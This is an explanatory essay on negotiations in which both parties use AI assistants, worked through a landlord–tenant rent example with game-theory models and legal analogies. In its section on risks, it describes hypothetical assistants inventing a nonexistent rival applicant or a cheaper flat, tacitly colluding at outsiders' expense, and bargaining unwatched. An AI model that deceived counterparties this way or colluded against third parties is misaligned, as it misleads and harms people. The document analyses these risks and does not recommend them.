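# When Each Side of a Conversation Has Its Own AI Assistant

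## How two assistants come to shape one conversation

One AI assistant can help a person write a message, and another can help the recipient read and answer it. Researchers call the general phenomenon AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy gave the usual definition in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), describing it as communication between people in which a computational agent works for one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve what that person wants from the exchange or the relationship. Talking to Siri falls outside the definition because Siri does not represent another person. So does the ranking of a social media feed, which supports communication only indirectly.

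The two people in the conversation are the parties, and an AI system that works for one of them is that party's assistant. Assistance is one-sided if only one party has an assistant and two-sided if both do.

### From suggested replies to sending messages

The typical tool in 2020 was Gmail's smart reply, which offered three short answers to an incoming email. The user could pick one, edit it or ignore them all. Hancock and colleagues compared this to a principal giving some authority to an agent who acts for them, though with smart replies the user kept nearly all of it. A few tools already went further. Crystal, for example, used a recipient's social media profile to tell the sender how that person liked to be addressed. Most tools served senders, but Hancock and colleagues expected receivers to get their own, for instance to detect emotion or lies.

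People now use general chatbots both to word their messages and to plan their conversations. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30 who had asked AI for advice on dealing with others. At work, they were content to let the AI produce the wording. With partners, friends and parents, they mostly wanted to use their own words, and used the AI to work out what the other person was thinking, then to plan a response or rehearse the conversation. Wan and Hwang call this AI-guided communication and distinguish it from the 2020 concept because the AI may never write or edit the message. It still belongs in an account of two-sided assistance, because a message worded entirely by a person can carry out a plan that an AI supplied, and the text may not show it.

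Assistants have also begun to act on users' behalf. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a plugin for Apple Messages. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the plugin can search old conversations, summarise group chats, draft replies and send them from a Mac. The user approves each message and its recipients unless they have granted persistent permission, according to *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, a note on the plugin by the law firm Holland & Hart. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* also describes tasks that run automatically whenever a new Gmail or Slack message arrives.

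### One exchange, step by step

For example, a landlord and a tenant, each with an AI assistant, might discuss a rent rise by message. The tenant now pays $1,800 a month. The landlord would rather find a new tenant than accept less than $1,900. The tenant would pay up to $2,100 before moving out. Neither knows the other's limit.

The landlord was thinking of asking for $2,000. Her assistant suggests opening at $2,200 and keeping the $1,900 to herself. This strategic advice changes the conversation before anyone has written a word. The assistant then drafts a courteous paragraph about market rents, without the line she would have included about how glad she is to have him as a tenant. Finally, someone has to decide what to send. She may read the draft and add the friendly line, or glance at it and press send, or she may have given the assistant permission to send messages by itself.

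The tenant pastes the message into his own assistant and asks whether she means it. His assistant influences him by interpreting the message. If it describes $2,200 as an opening bid, he will probably make an offer. If it describes the message as a polite way of getting him out, he may start looking at other flats. His assistant can then influence the strategy, drafting and sending of his reply, and her assistant interprets what arrives. One message and one answer therefore include eight points at which an assistant can influence the exchange, four for each party. Each assistant's output becomes part of the other's input, even if neither party suspects that the other has an assistant.

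The $1,900 and the $2,100 are reservation values, the worst terms each party would accept. Because the landlord's figure is below the tenant's, any rent between the two leaves both better off than no deal. Compared with no deal, a rent of *P* dollars gains the landlord *P* − 1,900 and the tenant 2,100 − *P*. These gains always add up to $200 a month, which is the joint gain, the total value that an agreement creates for both parties. A rent of $2,000 gives each of them $100, while a rent of $2,080 gives the landlord $180 and the tenant $20.

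If the landlord and tenant discuss only the rent, an assistant can improve its user's share only at the other party's expense, though it can also make a deal more or less likely. Adding a second issue can make both better off. Suppose a two-year lease is worth $60 a month to the landlord, who wants to avoid an empty flat, and costs the tenant only $20 a month in lost flexibility. Including it raises their joint gain to $240 a month. At a rent of $1,960, each would gain $120, up from $100 under the earlier even split. But to find that trade, one of them has to disclose something about what the lease is worth to them, so an assistant that advises keeping everything secret will miss it.

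Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, designed an experiment around the same tension. Groups of three people traded coloured chips, and each person had private values for the colours. The researchers compared the group's total gain with the most that any set of trades could have produced, and they measured individual gains separately. An assistant may get its user a larger share of the gains without increasing the total.

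### Advisor, coach and delegate

The assistant's influence depends partly on who proposes a move and who decides on it. Zhu and colleagues tested three arrangements using the same underlying model. An advisor proposes a move, which the user may accept, change or discard. A coach waits for the user's own move and comments on it before it goes out. A delegate chooses and acts without asking; in their experiment, the user could read its reasons but could not veto or change what it did.

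In the rent case, a coach would point out that the tenant's draft, "I can go to $2,100 but that's my limit", would reveal his reservation value. An advisor would have written a $1,900 offer for him to send from the start, and a delegate would have sent that offer itself.

The arrangements form a rough scale of control, from the coach, which leaves most of the initiative to the person, to the delegate, which leaves none. Commercial products let users move along this scale by changing a setting. The Messages plugin is an advisor while the user approves each text and becomes something close to a delegate once the user grants persistent permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Allow all actions" option, which removes the additional approval prompts and which OpenAI says carries elevated risk. Habit can have the same effect as the setting, as when a landlord approves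 every draft without reading it.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a study finds that tenants with an assistant pay $50 a month less than tenants without one. A tenant could use that result, but it would not show what happens once the landlord gets an assistant too. To show that, a study has to compare pairs in which neither, one or both parties have an assistant. The invented figures below show how far one-sided evidence can mislead. The last column counts failed talks as zero.

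| Who has an assistant | Average rent agreed | Talks that end in a deal | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2,000 | 90% | $180 |
| Landlord only | $2,050 | 90% | $180 |
| Tenant only | $1,950 | 90% | $180 |
| Both | $2,000 | 75% | $150 |

The loss appears only in the fourth row. In the first three, the only harm assistants do is to move money from one party to the other. The one-sided rows are still necessary because they show the spillover, which is the effect of one party's assistant on the other. Here, the unassisted tenant pays $50 more because of the other party's assistant.

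Few experiments compare conversations in which both people, one person or neither has an AI assistant. Naaman describes one in *My AI must have been broken*, a talk on the field. In it, 219 pairs of people discussed an issue while both, one or neither had smart replies. Zhu and colleagues gave everyone in a group access to the same kind of assistant and compared the results with those of earlier groups that had no AI, so they had no condition in which only one person had access. Even with access, between 28 and 38 percent of their participants in each arrangement never used the AI to make a proposal.

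The meaning of a two-sided result also depends on whether the assistants run on the same model. Two copies of a model have the same habits, so both might treat $2,000 as the natural rent or misread the same phrase. It also matters whether the assistants can communicate directly. In the rent example they interact only through texts that people send, but if both parties set up their assistants to answer incoming mail automatically, the assistants could bargain for several rounds with nobody watching.

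People in a conversation often don't know that the other party has an assistant. The person who installs the Messages plugin must approve its access, but the other people in the conversation are not asked. Paul Walsh, a security expert, told Sataua that they "will never be notified". Zhu and colleagues deliberately hid AI use from the other players so that people would respond to the offers and not to their source. Outside the laboratory, people guess, so actual use (how much a person used AI) has to be distinguished from perceived use (how much the partner believes they did). Even a wrong guess can have effects. Most of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed said they would take a partner's use of AI as a sign of effort, though a few called it perfunctory or a shortcut. All of them used AI for this purpose themselves, which probably made them more forgiving than most people.

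### Three risks

Tacit collusion occurs when parties coordinate without an agreement and benefit at someone else's expense. The standard example is sellers who keep prices high without ever discussing them. Landlords whose assistants all recommend a rent of $2,100 would also fit, since their tenants would pay more. A landlord and a tenant who quickly settle on $2,000 in a single conversation have not colluded, because settling is what they set out to do. But it could be tacit collusion if their assistants fell into a pattern that left a third person worse off, such as a flatmate who pays half the rent and is not in the chat.

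In an escalation, each side hardens in response to the other's replies. The landlord's assistant drafts a "final" figure, the tenant's assistant interprets it as a threat and recommends mentioning a lawyer, and her next message sets a deadline. The talks can collapse this way with $200 a month at stake. Much depends on the assistants' instructions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) prints a prompt used in one condition of an experiment on group discussion. It told OpenAI's GPT-4o to emphasise the user's view "firmly rather than seeking compromise" and, near the end of the conversation, to summarise the user's stance or "double down" on it. Two assistants with that prompt would have little room to back down.

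In a manipulation race, each side's assistant becomes more manipulative or more defensive because the other's does. The landlord's assistant hints at another applicant who does not exist. The prospective tenant's assistant begins to discount everything she writes and invents a cheaper flat across the street. One difference from escalation is that the tone may stay friendly throughout. Honest statements also lose credibility, so if there really is another applicant, the landlord no longer has a way to convince him of it.

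In both escalation and a manipulation race, one side reacts to the other, so a single aggressive or deceptive draft is not evidence of either.

### Ordinary failures of coordination

Two assistants can also spoil a conversation without competing. People rely on common ground, the things that both know and know the other knows. If the tenant's assistant tells him that the landlord is worried about an empty flat, he has an idea about her that she doesn't know about and can't correct. Zhu and colleagues, drawing on older research into group work, warn that delegating a shared task can disrupt the "cooperative awareness" that people use to coordinate and infer one another's intent. Hancock and colleagues raised the related possibility in 2020 that once receivers know AI adjusts style, they may stop treating style as information about the sender. They might, for example, no longer take a warm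 apology as a sign that the sender is sorry.

Misread intent is easier to measure. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model write a short argument for one of five positions on a debate topic, ranging from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A separate call to the same model then had to identify the position from the text alone. Across 112 topics, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70 percent of the time under the default set-up. Mild views were recovered least often. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" in 99.6 percent of trials but plain "agree" in only 14.7 percent, and it read roughly four in five of its moderate positions as the extreme version of the same view. The best remedy they tried, more reasoning combined with an instruction to check the result, raised GPT-5.4's overall rate from 59 to 77.5 percent.

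Some of this may be an artefact of the scale, since people also find the line between "agree" and "agree strongly" blurry. But blurriness alone should produce errors in both directions, and all nine models hardened moderate positions more often than they softened extreme ones. Liu and colleagues also asked nine people to read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on one topic. Where the original position was "disagree", most readers saw no hardening, while the model consistently read the arguments as "disagree strongly". Where it was "agree", all 20 arguments the model wrote took the opposite side. Errors can therefore arise both when a model writes an argument and when it reads one.

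When an assistant rewords a message in a rent negotiation, it is less likely to lose a figure such as $2,000 than to lose a nuance of opinion in a debate, but it can still change how firmly the person seems to hold to that figure. A tenant who writes "I'd be more comfortable around $2,000" leaves room for $2,050. If the tenant's assistant turns this into a refusal to pay more than $2,000, the tenant has unintentionally ruled out a rent they were still open to discussing.

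Finally, there are messages that neither person wrote or read closely. The landlord types "say 2,050 and ask if the boiler's ok", and her assistant expands this into three paragraphs. The tenant's assistant condenses them into a line about the rent. He accepts the rent and doesn't mention the boiler. In January, she points to the message sent to his phone in her name, which asked him about the boiler in plain English.

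## What game theory predicts when both sides have an assistant

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Whether to use an assistant is such a choice, because the landlord's assistant may help her a lot while the tenant has none, but much less once he gets his own. In the simplest model, each party either uses an assistant or doesn't, and each combination of choices gives each party a payoff. The payoffs in this table are invented, and any fees, time and goodwill a party loses by using an assistant are already subtracted. The landlord's payoff comes first in each cell.

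| | Tenant does without | Tenant adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord does without | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| Landlord adopts | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

### When the race to adopt hurts both parties

If the tenant does without an assistant, the landlord gets 13 by adopting one and 10 otherwise. If he adopts one, she gets 8 by adopting and 6 otherwise. Adopting is therefore her dominant strategy: it gives her a higher payoff whatever he does. The tenant faces the same payoffs, so both adopt and get 8 each, although they would have got 10 each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

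If the payoffs when both sides adopt rise from 8 to 11 and the others stay the same, adopting is still dominant, because 13 beats 10 and 11 beats 6. An outside observer would see the same race to adopt, but both sides now end up better off than if neither had adopted. Rapid adoption by both sides is therefore poor evidence of either harm or benefit.

The two cases differ in whether two-sided assistance raises the joint gain by more than it costs. If *G* is the change in joint gain when both parties adopt, and *C* is the total cost of the two assistants, an even split leaves each party with 10 + (*G* − *C*)/2. A net loss of 4 gives them 8 each, and a net gain of 2 gives them 11 each. The formula leaves out money that the assistants only move from one party to the other, because two equally good assistants cancel each other out. Finding the trade between the rent and a longer lease would raise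 *G*. Collapsed talks would lower it, and enough of them would make *G* negative even before subtracting *C*.

More extreme payoffs change the game. If two assistants did so much damage that each party got only 5, a landlord who expected the tenant to adopt one would do better without one, getting 6 instead of 5. Each party would want to be the only one with an assistant, which game theorists call a game of Chicken. Other assistants may be useful only in pairs, for instance because they find trades by exchanging information. If a lone adopter got 9 and two adopters got 11 each, neither party would have a reason to adopt first, and both might remain without assistants, at 10 each.

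### Why a party may want a tougher representative

In the adoption game, each party either has an assistant or doesn't. In practice, a party also chooses the assistant's instructions, and the best instructions may not be the honest ones. The economist Schelling (1956) explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining*, using the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. If he only says that he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him a total of over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

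A representative can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling described a bargaining agent whose instructions are hard or impossible to change and visible to the other side. In the rent example, the tenant would pay up to $2,100, but he could send an assistant that cannot agree to more than $1,920. Giving up his freedom to compromise improves his position, because a landlord who believes the assistant has this limit must choose between gaining $20 a month and gaining nothing.

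The landlord can do the same. If her assistant cannot accept less than $2,080, no rent satisfies both sets of instructions, and the $200 joint gain is lost. Schelling compared this to two people bargaining by letter. If each signs a binding final offer before the other's arrives, there is no sale. When both sides can commit, the first to do so has an advantage, but trying to be first raises the risk of a stalemate.

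But a party sometimes wants a representative who is gentle rather than tough. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied competing firms whose owners write pay contracts for their managers. When the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner rewards production by more than it adds to profit. The manager then produces more, and a rival who expects this produces less. When firms with differentiated products compete on price, each owner rewards sales by less than they add to profit. The manager, less eager for sales, then charges more, and the rival can raise its price too. Haggling over rent resembles the first case if firmness makes the other party give way. A quarrel between friends may resemble the second, since a conciliatory message often gets a conciliatory answer. If so, each friend would gain from an assistant a little gentler than themselves.

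With a wide enough choice of contracts, delegation can even produce cooperation. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990) proved in *Observable Contracts* that if everyone knows the contracts, every Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can become the unique equilibrium of the game in which the players first appoint agents. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse, and an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In their example of a market with two firms, "optimal" means optimal for the firms, because the customers are not players.

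All this depends on the other side seeing the instructions. A secret limit of $1,920 cannot persuade the landlord of anything until the talks have already begun to fail. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that hidden contracts cannot work as commitments if everyone knows that the agent shares the principal's preferences and that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to do the job. He found that they can work when those conditions fail. Even when the instructions are visible, according to *Commitments with Third Parties*, a principal benefits from an agent only if the principal can cut off further communication with the agent, or cut the agent off from the opponent.

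A tenant's claim that "my assistant won't let me go above $1,920" is weak because the landlord knows the tenant can rewrite a chat assistant's instructions at any moment. A delegate that acts under fixed permissions comes closer to Schelling's agent, provided that the landlord can see the permissions and the tenant can't secretly change them.

### Misleading one's own assistant

A party can also make an assistant tougher by giving it false information. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analysed this for learning agents, programs that play the same game many times on a user's behalf and adjust as they go. These agents minimise regret, meaning that over a long run no single fixed action would have done noticeably better in hindsight. Each user tells their agent what they want, and the agents then play each other. Users can have reason to misstate their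 aims, even though each agent does its best for the aims it is given.

Kolumbus and Nisan showed that it often isn't. In one example, two firms each decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs a firm 1/2 to make. Each firm reports a cost to its own agent.

| Costs reported | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report the true 1/2 | 1/36 (0.028) | 1/36 (0.028) | 2/3 |
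| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 the truth | 1/32 (0.031) | 1/64 (0.016) | 5/8 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/50 (0.020) | 1/50 (0.020) | 3/5 |

When firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces too much. That alone would reduce firm 1's profit, but firm 2's agent responds by cutting output from 1/6 to 1/8, so firm 1 earns more overall. Once firm 2 realizes this, it misreports too. The last row shows the equilibrium, where both firms earn less than if both had told the truth. Kolumbus and Nisan call this "a sort of a prisoners' dilemma". The firms' customers benefit because the price falls.

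The result doesn't hold for every game. In another of their examples, one player's honest report earns a payoff of 2, but when both players misreport, the payoffs approach 3 and 4, and both do better than if they had been honest. In a variant of matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, either can gain by being the only one to misreport, but in equilibrium both get exactly what they would have got by reporting honestly. The proofs also rely on the agents playing many rounds and learning from each other's behaviour, but two assistants exchanging six messages about a flat have little time to learn.

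In a short negotiation, a false limit mostly makes the user's own assistant hold out for better terms. If the tenant tells his assistant that he can't pay more than $1,980, and the landlord tells hers that she can't take less than $2,020, the assistants will correctly report that no deal is possible under those limits. A party who reads the exchange may notice the problem and back down, but one who has left everything to the assistant might not.

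### Careful letters and cheap talk

Tactics matter less if people can learn what the other party wants or means, and one way to learn this is from how much trouble the other party took. Michael Spence's 1973 model of job-market signalling formalised this idea. A signal is informative if sending it is worth the trouble for people who have the quality in question but not for those who don't.

Suppose being forgiven is worth 10 units of effort to anyone who has let a friend down. Writing a page of specific, thoughtful apology takes 4 units for someone who is sorry and 12 for someone who isn't, because he has to imagine regrets he doesn't have. Only the sorry person will write the page, so the friend can rely on it as a sign of regret. If both have an assistant that reduces the effort to 1 unit for the sorry person and 2 for the other, both will write a page, and the friend can no longer tell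 from it whether the writer is sorry.

The sorry person could try to stand out by writing more. Six pages would take the insincere writer 12 units of effort, which is more than forgiveness is worth, and the sincere writer 6. The friend could then tell them apart again, but the sincere writer would need 6 units where one page used to take 4, even though each page now takes a quarter of the effort. This is because the assistant reduced the insincere writer's effort per page from three times the sincere writer's to twice. If it made their effort equal, the friend couldn't tell them apart by the length of their letters.

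*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models this mechanism in a market for AI help, where applicants of high or low ability write to an employer who can't see whether they used AI. When weaker applicants can imitate stronger ones more easily, the stronger ones have to write better to stand out. That extra effort can outweigh the savings from AI, so welfare can fall even though the employer still identifies everyone's ability correctly. An AI provider can profit from improving its tool for weaker applicants, because stronger applicants then have to buy more of it. Signals that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial, help the employer tell applicants apart. For an apology, the equivalent would be turning up in person or repairing the damage. The employer in the model has no assistant, so the model covers only help for senders.

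These models assume that readers know how little effort good writing now takes. Some do, such as the employers on a freelancing platform who soon gave less weight to tailored cover letters (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, *Signaling in the Age of AI*). But *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their messages, despite the wide use of generative AI. As long as that continues, an insincere writer with an assistant does better than the models predict.

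Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send and commits nobody to anything. Cheap talk can still carry information if the parties' interests overlap. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when interests are identical, and talk conveys nothing when they are directly opposed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that between these extremes, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

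For example, suppose a tenant has seen some damp and his landlord hasn't. The repair could cost anything from nothing to $1,000, with every amount equally likely. The landlord wants to spend exactly what the repair needs, and the tenant would like her to spend $100 more. She can't rely on an exact figure from him, because if she did, he would always add $100. But she can believe him if he only says whether the damp is minor, meaning under $300, or serious. If he says "minor", she spends the average for that range, $150, and if he says "serious", she spends $650. A tenant with exactly $300 of damage would like $400 spent, which is $250 away from either amount, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. With less damage he prefers "minor", and with more he prefers "serious", so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted $250 extra instead of $100, she couldn't learn anything from what he said.

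A better-written message doesn't help here, because the obstacle is the $100 difference between what the two sides want. An assistant could still affect the exchange in other ways. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a scale and verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold facts but not lie, at the other. Many people dislike lying, which makes their statements somewhat believable. If people find it easier to approve a false sentence than to write one, assistants will push conversations towards cheap talk. If assistants ask for dated photographs and repair quotes, they will push conversations towards verifiable disclosure. Assistants also make long exchanges less tedious, which could help, because *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) showed that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even if only one side has private information.

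### Restraint when people meet again

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is easier to sustain when the same people expect to play again. A landlord and tenant who renew the lease every year could both do without assistants, on the understanding that if either adopts one, both will use them from the next year on. Whether that threat is enough depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff now, including the chance that the lease will be renewed.

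Doing without for good is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). A party who adopts gets 13 this year and 8 in every later one, worth 13 + 8δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 13 + 8δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 13 − 5δ, so the condition is

δ ≥ (13 − 10)/(13 − 8) = 0.6.

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from a year of cheating and a year of punishment. A harsher threat would not lower the threshold, because a party can always guarantee itself 8 by adopting.

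If the landlord values next year's money at 95 percent of this year's and thinks the tenant has a 70 percent chance of staying, her discount factor is about 0.67 and restraint can hold. If the chance is 60 percent, her discount factor is 0.57, which is too low for restraint to hold. Someone selling a used car to a stranger has a discount factor close to zero. Even a high discount factor doesn't guarantee restraint, since both parties adopting an assistant every year is also an equilibrium.

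Restraint also requires each party to notice what the other does. If the tenant takes two years to realise that the landlord has an assistant, the landlord gets 13 twice before the punishment starts, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.6, and the threshold rises to about 0.77. If the tenant never notices, no amount of patience will sustain restraint. A tenant may also mistake a well-written email for AI output and start the punishment when nobody has broken the understanding.

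The same calculation describes tacit collusion. Take two landlords on the same street, and replace "do without" with "keep the rent at $2,100" and "adopt" with "undercut". With the same payoffs, they can sustain the high rent if δ is at least 0.6. When a landlord and tenant both do without assistants, each gives up a chance at 13, but nobody outside the conversation loses. When two landlords both keep the rent high, they earn 20 between them instead of 16, and their tenants pay the difference. Both arrangements are easier to sustain when conduct is easier to observe, which a custom of declaring AI use would achieve in the first case and a public register of every rent in the second.

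Sometimes the parties themselves could be harmed. If the makers of both assistants earned more from longer conversations, each assistant could keep raising new points while the other answered them. People make a similar complaint about lawyers who bill by the hour.

### When both assistants come from the same company

Competitors can also coordinate without repeated interaction. If two landlords ask the same model what rent to charge, both may get the answer $2,100, even if they have no history and have made no threats. Each still has an incentive to undercut the other, so their prices stay aligned only as long as both follow the advice, but many users don't question a number that looks sensible.

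The company behind the assistants can go further, since it chooses the default behaviour for both sides. The payoffs are the same as in the adoption game, but everyone now has an assistant and the choice is between a restrained setting and an aggressive one. A vendor picks one setting for all its users, and a fraction *p* of the people they deal with are also its customers. If other companies' assistants are restrained, the restrained setting gives the vendor's users 10. The aggressive one gives them 13 against outsiders and 8 against each other, an average of 13 − 5*p*, so restraint is better for them if *p* is above 0.6. The algebra is the same as in the repeated game, because the damage done by an aggressive assistant comes back to the vendor's own customers, just as it came back in a later year in that game. If other companies' assistants are all aggressive, restraint gives the vendor's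 users an average of 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) and aggression gives them 8, so the threshold is 0.5.

A vendor with most of the market would thus have a reason to make its assistants less combative if it cared about its users' average result. But it may care more about sales, and in Vaccari's model a provider can profit from a race among its customers. If the users are competing landlords, caring about their average result would also give the vendor a reason to keep rents high.

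How much assistants know about each other also matters. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, modelled programs that have only partial information about their opponents, which might be only that both belong to the same model family or company. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, more transparency increased the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain, and also increased cooperation when successful strategies spread through a population. The games had no repeated play between the same two players.

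### Assistants that can read or bind one another

Full transparency is the extreme case. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that will choose an action, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both parties in the adoption game submit the instruction "if the other program is identical to this one, do without; otherwise, adopt". The texts match, and each party gets 10. A party who submits anything else faces an opponent that adopts, and gets 8 at most. Neither can gain by changing programs, so both do without, even though they play only once.

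Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this sort can support any feasible result that gives each player at least the payoff the others can't stop them from getting, which is 8 in the adoption game. The even split is one such result. Another is a lottery in which the landlord alone adopts one time in three, which gives her an average of 11 and the tenant about 8.7. The theorem doesn't determine which result the parties will choose. Conditional promises can also harm outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price, which can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

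Matching texts is fragile, since one extra comma would turn cooperation into conflict. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run each other instead, so that two programs that behave alike are treated the same. Other programs look for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. Language models can also write programs for such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that the models reached approximate program equilibria and that both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. For a rent negotiation, the most useful extension may be *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, where a program can decide whether to reveal private information based on the other program. The tenant's assistant could reveal his $2,100 limit only to an assistant that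 would reveal the landlord's $1,900 in return and not exploit what it learned.

That still leaves the question of which deal to make. Suppose each party can hold firm or yield, and that these are their monthly gains in dollars:

| | Tenant yields | Tenant holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord yields | 100, 100 | 20, 180 |
| Landlord holds firm | 180, 20 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. If the landlord and the tenant are each sure that the other will yield, each expects $180, and an even split of $100 looks like a loss to both. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, proposed a way around such disagreements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played.

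In their example, two countries each appoint a commission to decide whether to claim a desert with oil under it. If both claim it with armies, they fight a war worth −3 to each. The countries instead tell their commissions to send no armies and to treat a clash between unarmed claims as if it were also worth −3. The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should play the same way. But where they would have gone to war, they now have an unarmed clash, which is really worth 1 to each country. Neither government has to predict what its commission will do. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the matching one.

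The pretended −3 is essential, as the rent example shows. Suppose the parties agree that if both assistants hold firm, a mediator will set the rent at $2,000 for a fee worth $40 a month to each party. Deadlock then brings each party $60 instead of nothing. If the assistants take the $60 into account, holding firm becomes the better choice whatever the other side does ($180 instead of $100 if the other yields, $60 instead of $20 if it holds firm). They then always end up with the mediator, even where they would otherwise have settled for $100 each. If they bargain as though deadlock were still worth nothing, they yield as often as before, and the parties gain $60 each whenever they deadlock.

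Later work relaxes some of the requirements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the improvement into the programs as a renegotiation step. The programs use this step only if their first choices would have produced a wasteful result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players also make payments, burn money or sell a contract on the outcome to an outsider. In one version of Chicken, payments let the players move every result halfway towards a player's best one, so that each player loses 2 instead of 9 in a crash while the order of the outcomes stays the same. In randomly generated games, payments made such improvements more common and larger.

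Ordinary chat assistants don't meet the assumptions behind these results. Each assistant sees the other side's messages but not the instructions behind them. Two copies of one model with different prompts count as different programs, so knowing that the other party uses the same product reveals very little about how its assistant will behave. An assistant also can't bind its user, who can overrule it, open a new chat or write the next message by hand.

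Language models also seem unlikely to play two games the same way just because the payoffs match. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that AI negotiators could work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use that to get better terms for themselves. Their agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what the issues were worth. A safe Pareto improvement that changed the wording of the opening might therefore change the result.

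Two delegates on a shared platform could come closer to the theory if the platform showed each party the other's instructions and locked both sets until the talks ended. The landlord would then have to accept that she could not change her instructions once the bargaining had started.

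## Evidence from disputes where both sides hire a lawyer or broker

Lawyers and real-estate agents spoke for both sides of a conversation long before AI could. For some kinds of dispute, researchers have compared the results when neither side, one side or both had a lawyer. Few studies of AI assistants make this comparison. One important difference is that a lawyer often has to persuade a judge or an arbitrator, while an AI assistant's drafts go straight to the other party.

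### Hiring a lawyer as a promise to cooperate

Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, argued that lawyers can help clients who don't trust each other cooperate, although many people believe that lawyers make quarrels worse. They began with two parties who dispute $100 without lawyers. Each party knows some facts that help their own case and some that hurt it, and each hands over an envelope of information before a judge decides. A party can cooperate by including everything or defect by leaving out the damaging facts. If one party defects, the other must spend $15 to uncover some of those facts.

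If both cooperate, each gets $50. If both defect, the judge still splits the money evenly, but each has spent $15 and ends up with $35. If only one defects, that party gets $70 and the other gets $30, less the $15 spent on digging. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the adoption game.

Now suppose the parties must hire lawyers, and some lawyers have a reputation for always cooperating. Gilson and Mnookin added three conditions. Each client learns whom the other has hired before the case begins. A client who has chosen a cooperative lawyer can switch at no cost if the other has hired a fighter, or "gladiator". After that, nobody can change lawyers. These conditions make it safe to start with a cooperative lawyer. If the other client does the same, both get $50. If not, the first client switches and gets $35, the same as if they had hired a gladiator from the start.

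The lawyer also needs a reason to stay cooperative when a client later asks for dirty tricks. Clients can be expected to pay extra for a lawyer whom the other side trusts, and a lawyer who cheats loses that income. This can happen if the opposing lawyer recognises the cheating and tells colleagues, even without proving it in court.

Gilson and Mnookin found signs of such a market among divorce specialists in Northern California. The lawyers they interviewed knew one another and agreed on who was cooperative and who was not. The cooperative ones usually exchanged documents informally, and several turned away clients who wanted a fight. The interviews were few and informal, so Gilson and Mnookin called their conclusions only suggestive. In commercial cases, they argued, the growth of the profession had made reputations harder to establish, and sometimes one side had nothing to gain from cooperating.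 In New York in the 1970s, for example, anyone who owed money could profit from delay, because a losing defendant owed at most 6 percent interest for the time before judgment, while market rates rose as high as 21.5 percent by the end of 1980.

Cooperation between opposing lawyers can also break down because lawyers who bill by the hour both earn more from a longer fight, and because an important client can press a cooperative lawyer to defect. American professional rules give the client much of the say over lawful tactics and limit the lawyer's right to withdraw. One lawyer under this pressure said "en garde" to opposing counsel as a warning to stop relying on his goodwill, but Gilson and Mnookin noted that even this might breach the client's confidence. The Sedona Conference's *The Case for Cooperation* maintains that candour between opposing lawyers is compatible with zealous advocacy,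 but that doesn't settle what a lawyer should do when the client forbids candour.

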